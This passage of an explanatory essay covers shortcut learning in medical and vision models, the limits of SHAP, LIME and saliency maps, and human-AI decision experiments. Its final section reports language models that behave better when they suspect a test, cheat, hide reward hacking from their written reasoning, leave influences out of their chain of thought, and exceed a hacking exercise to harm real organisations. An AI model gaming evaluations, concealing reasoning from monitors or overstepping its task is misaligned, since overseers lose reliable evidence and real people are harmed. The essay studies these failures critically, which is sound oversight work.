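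In all these cases, the models learned from labelled examples. Many newer systems begin with unsupervised learning, in which a model gets data without the right answers and learns which items are alike or unusual. Developers then build many specialised models on top of it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in such models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.)

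Researchers built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, using 2,597 images from NIH and 535 from the public collection that DeGrave and colleagues had also used. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but in the public collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. The researchers used a method that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, and found that PubMedCLIP treated COVID-19 images as alike because they had similar writing on them. This could explain the false alarms if the public collection's images of patients without COVID-19 also have writing on them.

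General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, treated two photographs of garbage trucks as alike partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models responded to the people in fish photographs and hardly at all to the fish. Their accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6% when the researchers kept only photographs with people.

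Their factory example shows most clearly how an explanation can predict a failure. A simple model inspects products by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of faultless products. It missed only 4% of defects, but the explanation showed that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background, which had nothing to do with defects. This suggested that the model would do worse if the photographs lost their fine detail. The researchers then switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, which smooths them slightly. Most engineers would consider this an improvement, but the model then missed 26% of defects.

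An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found faults of this kind in every model for spotting unusual items that it examined. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a single fault in a foundation model can pass into every specialised model built on it.

### Drugs and genes

Shortcuts in molecular data are harder to recognise than the irrelevance of a logo to a truck. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* (2024) describes neural networks that predict how strongly a compound binds to a protein. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and researchers concluded that the networks had learned how compounds and proteins interact. Later control calculations and explanations showed that the networks mostly relied on memorised compounds. This works because similar compounds often bind to the same or related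 proteins with similar strength. Such a network is therefore likely to be useful for close relatives of known compounds but unreliable for a new kind of molecule, even if the protein is familiar.

*Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* (2021) reports a similar finding in genetics. Driver variants are mutations that help a cancer grow, and a predictor is meant to distinguish them from harmless mutations. If most of the known drivers are in a few famous cancer genes, a predictor can score well by recognising those genes. Developers usually keep similar sequences out of the test set to prevent memorisation, but the study points out that this doesn't address the problem. A better test is to compare variants within a single gene, as Zech and colleagues scored their network within a single hospital. A predictor that only recognises genes would have an AUC of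 about 0.5 on this test. It might still help a researcher choose which genes to study, but a doctor could not use it to decide whether a patient's particular mutation matters.

A review from January 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists shortcuts in many other fields, including finance and cybersecurity. Such a list can't show how common shortcuts are, because nobody knows how many models researchers inspected without finding one.

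### When data from elsewhere are enough

External validation alone would have shown that something was wrong with the COVID-19 detectors. Such a test works if the shortcut fails at the new sites and those sites have enough cases of the disease. It also depends less on human judgement than an explanation does, since nobody has to recognise that a marker is irrelevant.

But a lower score doesn't identify the cause. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also found that COVID-19 detectors did badly on X-rays from new sources, but had too few sources to determine whether the cause was differences between the sources, undisclosed image processing or something else. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023), a detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set of patients. The researchers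 considered age, sex, vaccination and disease severity, among other factors, and concluded that the model may not generalise well. That conclusion is little help to a hospital that wants to know whether the detector will work on its own patients.

Some shortcuts also work at new sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays in either collection, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on unfamiliar sources. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test. A model that learned the asthma pattern would probably pass too, because other hospitals also treat asthmatics with pneumonia intensively.

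In other cases, the necessary data aren't available in time. In the first months of the pandemic, researchers had a few hundred public COVID-19 images, many of them copied from journal articles, and no independent collection to test on. Testing the asthma rule would require records of asthmatics whom doctors had left untreated, and no hospital should withhold treatment to create them. A factory has no photographs from software it hasn't installed yet. But once an explanation suggests that fine detail matters, the factory's engineers can blur the old photographs and run the test in an afternoon.

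### From explanation to restriction or repair

Zech and colleagues mention a possible shortcut in models that detect collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. If a model's heat maps keep highlighting the tube, the model may be detecting the treatment and may miss patients who have not had it yet. Testing the model separately on untreated patients would check this hypothesis.

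Suppose 80 of 100 patients with collapsed lungs in the test set have tubes, and the model detects 95% of those cases but only 50% of the others. It finds 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100, which looks respectable. But it would miss about half of the cases in an emergency department, where hardly anyone has a tube yet. Testing the model on data from other hospitals might not reveal this, because they use the tubes too. If the model did equally well with and without tubes, the developers could drop the hypothesis that it relies on them, despite the heat maps.

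If the test confirms the fault, the quickest response is to narrow the model's applicability domain, the range of inputs for which its predictions have been shown to be reliable. The hospital could use the model only to follow up patients who already have tubes, and not in the emergency department. The factory could keep its inspection model but require a new test before any change to the image software. A restriction works only if staff can recognise the excluded cases. A tube is easy to see, but Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that a chest X-ray's contrast and sharpness can also serve as shortcuts, and staff on a busy ward will not measure those.

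A repair lets the model keep its full range of uses, but it usually takes more work. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute images both with and without the disease, and that clinicians should help identify possible shortcuts. Zech and colleagues' balanced data set supports the first suggestion, since the network trained on it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training images. Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair CLIP by removing the internal features that responded most strongly to text. This could in principle help every model built on CLIP, but it would also hurt the performance of any model that has to recognize text in images.

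Another repair for X-ray models is to remove everything outside the lungs from the images. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Bassi and Attux did this before classifying the images. Further tests still found a bias from the image databases, even though the heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. Developers therefore need to test a repaired model on cases where the old shortcut would give the wrong answer, even if its heat maps look sensible.

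## When explanations are wrong or mislead their readers

Bassi and Attux's lung-only COVID-19 detector was biased even though its heat maps looked reassuring. This can happen because a separate procedure produces the map, and the result depends partly on choices built into that procedure. Even an accurate explanation can mislead people who think it answers a different question, or who stop checking a prediction once they have seen reasons for it.

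### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME explains a prediction by testing how it changes when the inputs change slightly. Suppose a model gives a ward patient a 30% risk of deterioration. LIME makes many copies of her record with slightly different values for measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble her record. If the fitted slope is 1.5 percentage points of risk for each extra breath a minute, and she takes six more breaths a minute than the average patient, breathing rate contributes 9 percentage points.

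The explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the model's risk is flat up to 25 breaths a minute and steep above that. For a patient at 22, copies with rates between 20 and 24 give a slope of zero, but copies with rates between 15 and 30 give a nonzero slope.

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change that follows. The order affects the credit, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The contribution of input j, out of p inputs, is

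$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all inputs, and S is a set of inputs already revealed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before j. The value v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest are unknown. The contributions always sum to the difference between the prediction for her and the average prediction. A model with 97 inputs, like eCART, has more than 10²⁹ possible sets, so software has to sample them or use faster methods that work only for certain kinds of model.

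The formula doesn't specify how to handle the unknown inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for patients who breathe fast and 10% for everyone else, ignoring oxygen levels. Half of all patients breathe fast, half have low oxygen, and 90% of those with low oxygen breathe fast. The average prediction is 20%. A patient with both signs gets 30%, which is 10 points above the average, and the formula has to divide those points between the two signs.

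SHAP can draw each unknown input from all patients, ignoring the correlation. Revealing her low oxygen then leaves the average at 20%, so oxygen gets no points and breathing gets all 10. SHAP can instead draw only from patients who match the values already revealed. Revealing low oxygen first then raises the average to 28%, because most patients with low oxygen breathe fast. Oxygen gets 8 points when it is revealed first and none when it is revealed second, for an average of 4. A third option is to take the unknown values from one healthy patient, whose own risk is 10%.

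| Source of the unknown values | Breathing rate | Oxygen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, ignoring correlation | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Patients who match the revealed inputs | +6 | +4 | +10 |
| One healthy patient | +20 | 0 | +20 |

All three rows follow the formula. The second row gives credit to an input the model never uses, and a doctor who saw it might expect the score to fall if she gave the patient oxygen. The first row avoids this error, but it runs the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as low oxygen with normal breathing, where a more complicated model might give strange predictions. The choice between these two doesn't always matter much. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt the predictions of tree-based models from each version of SHAP, the results were almost identical, although individual patients' explanations could still have differed.

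Many heat maps for images, also called saliency maps, use gradients. If S(x) is a network's score for pneumonia on image x, the simplest map shows

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A gradient map shows how quickly the network's score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The map can miss important pixels when the network is already certain, because small changes then barely affect the score. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often entirely black, to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, which produces a sharper picture. GradCAM uses gradients for the features in a late layer, so its maps show regions instead of single pixels.

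### Checking the maps against the model

A saliency map can look sharp without accurately reflecting what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so its maps should change. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network to memorise them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

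Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, its map still showed a recognisable bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original, a change that someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed.

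These are minimum requirements, since a saliency map can change along with the model and still be wrong. The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A hospital would therefore learn more from running the check on its own task than from a general list of good and bad methods.

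A harder test is whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same feature to images of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if this switched its answer to the class trained with that feature more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10%.

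The heat maps highlighted the tag when a faulty network processed an image containing it, but they also tended to highlight it for normal networks, which did not use it. For hand X-rays, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. When the images contained no tag or stripes, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

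The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4, even among people the researchers had told about possible shortcuts. Explanations usually lowered it to 3. It fell to 2 only among people who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective even for unknown shortcuts.

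### Methods that disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

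The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs divided into patches, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

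Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is exactly average, and the predicted risk rises steeply with blood pressure. The gradient will be large, because a small change in blood pressure would matter. SHAP may give blood pressure no credit, because it doesn't make this patient different from the average one. A user therefore has to know what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues surveyed people about how to resolve disagreements, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do. Automatic quality scores don't reliably settle disagreements either, since Selbæk and Hammer found that two common ones were better for a deliberately damaged explanation than for the intact one.

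### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often read an explanation to find out what would happen if an input changed. A rejected borrower may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether a mark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that people cannot rely on SHAP or integrated gradients to answer such questions.

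Their main theorem covers any feature attribution method that is complete and linear, two properties that people usually regard as strengths. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's contribution depends only on its own curve.

The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

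Now suppose that a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly recognising a fall, and specificity the chance of correctly recognising a rise, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the user follows,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 50% on both. A rule that guarantees 70% on one can guarantee at most 30% on the other, so no rule is better than guessing.

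When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models predict the chance of approval from income alone, and both average 50%. Both give an applicant who earns $50,000 a 60% chance, so her income gets +10 points in each. In one model, the chance rises from 55% at $45,000 to 65% at $55,000, while in the other it falls from 65% to 55% over the same range. The +10 is a correct comparison with the average applicant, but she can't tell from it whether a raise would help.

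The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in a flexible class. It doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about how a prediction differs from the average. It also doesn't apply to models known to be linear, or to LIME or plain gradients, which have weaknesses of their own. SHAP may be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even in a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average.

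They also trained networks on five tables and three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test, while LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tables. To test direction, they took a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the input raises the output. This misreads SHAP, but researchers do make this kind of mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took SHAP values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results.

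A more reliable approach is to change the input and rerun the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. Five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms, according to a formula that Bilodeau and colleagues derive. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs that might act together. For ten pixels, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs.

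### Whether readers catch the model's mistakes

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an interpretable model, which needs no post-hoc explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights.

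In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), and a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. These results are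 compatible with the asthma example, because the people who found that pattern in a model's graphs were inspecting the model itself and had no case to decide.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) studied post-hoc explanations of an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted by LIME reached 88%. Based on the reported spread, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −2.5 to +0.5 points, so any benefit from the highlighting was small at best. Explanations written by an expert didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

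Explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but averaging the results concealed these opposite effects. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this tendency to agree.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed these review data and found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already taken into account. People reading a beer review can already see that "delicious" is positive. The paper also found that in another experiment, on spotting deceptive text, all three explanations tested improved people's decisions. People are poor at spotting deception on their own, so an explanation has more to add.

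### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct medical evidence, a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Clinicians judged two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). In six other cases they saw an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions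 alone.

| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. Explanations might therefore have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. A more exact conclusion is that the experiment found no clear benefit and ruled out a complete remedy. On the central estimates, AI advice without explanations would do more harm than good once about 20% of cases had biased predictions, compared with about 33% for advice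 with explanations.

Newer studies mostly find small benefits from explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from experiments with 4,589 participants. On average, people did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but the explanations added little to the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

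Some results are more favourable. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 members of the public to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved performance. People without medical training may not know what the terms in a report imply, so they can learn something new from an explanation. A neurosurgeon probably learns less from a heat map of a brain scan.

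Explanations are also meant to help people decide when to overrule an AI, which they often do badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments, with and without explanations. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents update with new studies, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

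One alternative to giving people AI advice with explanations is to collect the person's judgement and the AI's independently and combine them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared such a method with explained AI advice in 16 experimental conditions involving 1,423 people, and the method was more accurate in 11. Among dermatologists, adding explanations to AI advice did not improve accuracy, while the independent method raised it by 3 percentage points. The method did worse in some conditions of a study on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance and so had little to contribute.

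### Validation before explanation

Two essays from 2021 argue that health care should put validation before explanation. In The Lancet Digital Health, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show that a network used part of the lung, but not whether it responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess which, and is likely to assume that the network responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation instead, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

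In Science, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations may make doctors feel they understand a prediction when they don't. The explanations come from a second model that imitates a black box, and they may not match how the black box reached its prediction. Babic and colleagues advise regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, with clinical trials where appropriate.

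The experiments with clinicians support both essays on bedside use, but an explanation can be less accurate and still help a developer audit a model. Suppose only one in five of the suspicious patterns in a set of heat maps is a real shortcut. An auditor who tests ten of them by altering the images can expect to find two shortcuts and waste eight tests. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't run those tests, and a map that is wrong four times out of five will probably do her more harm than good. She also needs the explanation to be right about this patient, while an auditor can look for patterns across thousands. Ghassemi and her co-authors allow for auditing, since they think such methods describe a model's overall behaviour more realistically than its reasons in one case.

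An audit can still miss a shortcut that the maps don't show or that nobody recognises. In the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps didn't reliably reveal which networks were faulty, and people reading them couldn't reliably tell, unless there was a specific suspicion to test. Clean heat maps are weak evidence that a model is sound, so developers still need data from elsewhere. For the doctor, a warning that a patient is unlike those the model was tested on may be more useful than a heat map. The note about the odd apartment worked this way for people estimating prices, but someone would have to test such a warning on a ward.

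## Language models that recognise tests and write their own explanations

eCART only produces a risk score, and an X-ray network only produces a diagnosis. A general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, takes in almost any text and writes a reply. A hospital could have one summarise records, draft letters and check drug doses. These models are black boxes too, since nobody can trace how billions of numbers combine into a sentence. But many of them write out their reasoning on the way to an answer, which looks like the explanation that other black boxes lack.

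### Too many tasks for one test set

A hospital that tests a sepsis score on its own patients will see roughly the same mix of cases when it uses the score. A language model has no fixed mix, because staff can ask it anything. Each kind of task needs its own test, since good results on writing letters are little evidence that the model gets doses right. If staff use the model for 20 kinds of task and the hospital wants to rule out a serious error rate above 1% in each, it needs about 300 error-free cases per task, or 6,000 in all, and someone qualified has to check every one.

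The model may also change before the hospital finishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, is dated September 1. Anthropic announced their successors ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The hospital can avoid much of this by narrowing the job, as Utah did when it limited an AI to topical acne treatments. If the task, the instructions and the model version are all fixed, the hospital can test a language model much as it would any other model, starting with past records and moving on to live patients. But fixing them also removes most of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

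Developers and regulators also want to know whether a model would deceive its users or exceed its permissions. Such behaviour may be rare, and waiting for it to happen in use is dangerous, so evaluators stage situations meant to provoke it. The results apply to actual use only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation.

### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 correctly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, or whether the suspicion changed what it did. Its behaviour in tests might be representative if it suspected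 a test just as often in real tasks, but if it rarely did, the tests would mostly measure how it behaves under a suspicion it seldom has in use.

In that second case, good test results would be much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model behaves well in 500 test runs, which would normally put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.6%. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only 20 runs resemble real use, and good behaviour in those 20 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

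*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. The experiment gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat, with or without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) On this task, a test labelled as one would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five.

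This is one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. On a larger set of staged tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so some of its apparent improvement in honesty may come from recognising traps.

Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid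 justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This advice seems right for deployment too, because a model that excuses harm in simulations will do real harm whenever it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour should be discounted more than its bad behaviour.

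In its system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it. Because the rating covers catastrophic risk, a hospital can learn very little from it about how often the model will misread a drug chart.

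For ordinary errors of that kind, the hospital has an advantage over a safety institute because it can run the model silently on live records, through the same software it would use later. If the input is no different from that in real use, the model can't use it to recognise the test. Silent running doesn't help much with rare misconduct, which might not come up for months.

### Reasons that the model writes itself

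A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. The model produces this text itself and can use it to reach the answer, whereas a SHAP explanation comes from a separate method. But the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer, so its faithfulness needs testing, as with any other explanation.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to test whether a model's chain of thought acknowledges what influenced its answer. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Some hints were innocent, such as the user's own opinion, and others were improper, such as a leaked piece of the grading program. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this study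 and repeats it on other models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't treat detail as a sign of honesty. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model in training for exploiting hints, it learned to exploit them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

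Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint.

| Measure | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Least faithful model | 39.7% |
| Most faithful model | 89.9% |
| Hint was an earlier answer attributed to the model | 35.5% |
| Hint was the user's opinion | 53.9% |
| Keyword search of the chain of thought | about 87.5% |
| Keyword search of the final answer | about 28.6% |

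A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The last two rows matter most for people using these models at work, who often read only the final answer.

Suppose a doctor gives a language model a patient's record that contains a colleague's note suggesting pneumonia. The model also suggests pneumonia, citing the cough and the fever. If the note swayed the model, the doctor may mistake a repeat of her colleague's guess for an independent opinion. The hospital can check for this by deleting such notes from a few hundred old records and rerunning the model. Where the answer changes, the hospital can count how often the model's original reasoning mentioned the note.

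The exact percentages in these studies are less certain than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to write down facts that favour one option, and the model might then base its answer on them, so the text would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but the doctor in the earlier example still wouldn't learn about the note.

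A chain of thought also reveals less if the model can do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's results, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

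### The penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers who find objectionable plans in a model's chain of thought might be tempted to train the model not to write them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did something like this by accident. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

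Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

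Google did not publish a count of hacks in the quoted passage, but if their number also rose by 26%, the run would look like this:

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only hacking-related words would have thought the problem had more than halved. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

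A buyer should therefore ask how the developer trained the model's reasoning and how faithful that reasoning was in tests. Training a model to give explanations that doctors find convincing could have a similar effect, though this run did not test that. An admission of a fault in the chain of thought is strong evidence of the fault, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

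### Looking at activations

Researchers can also look for information that a model has not written down. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from texts where some concept is present and from others where it is absent. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

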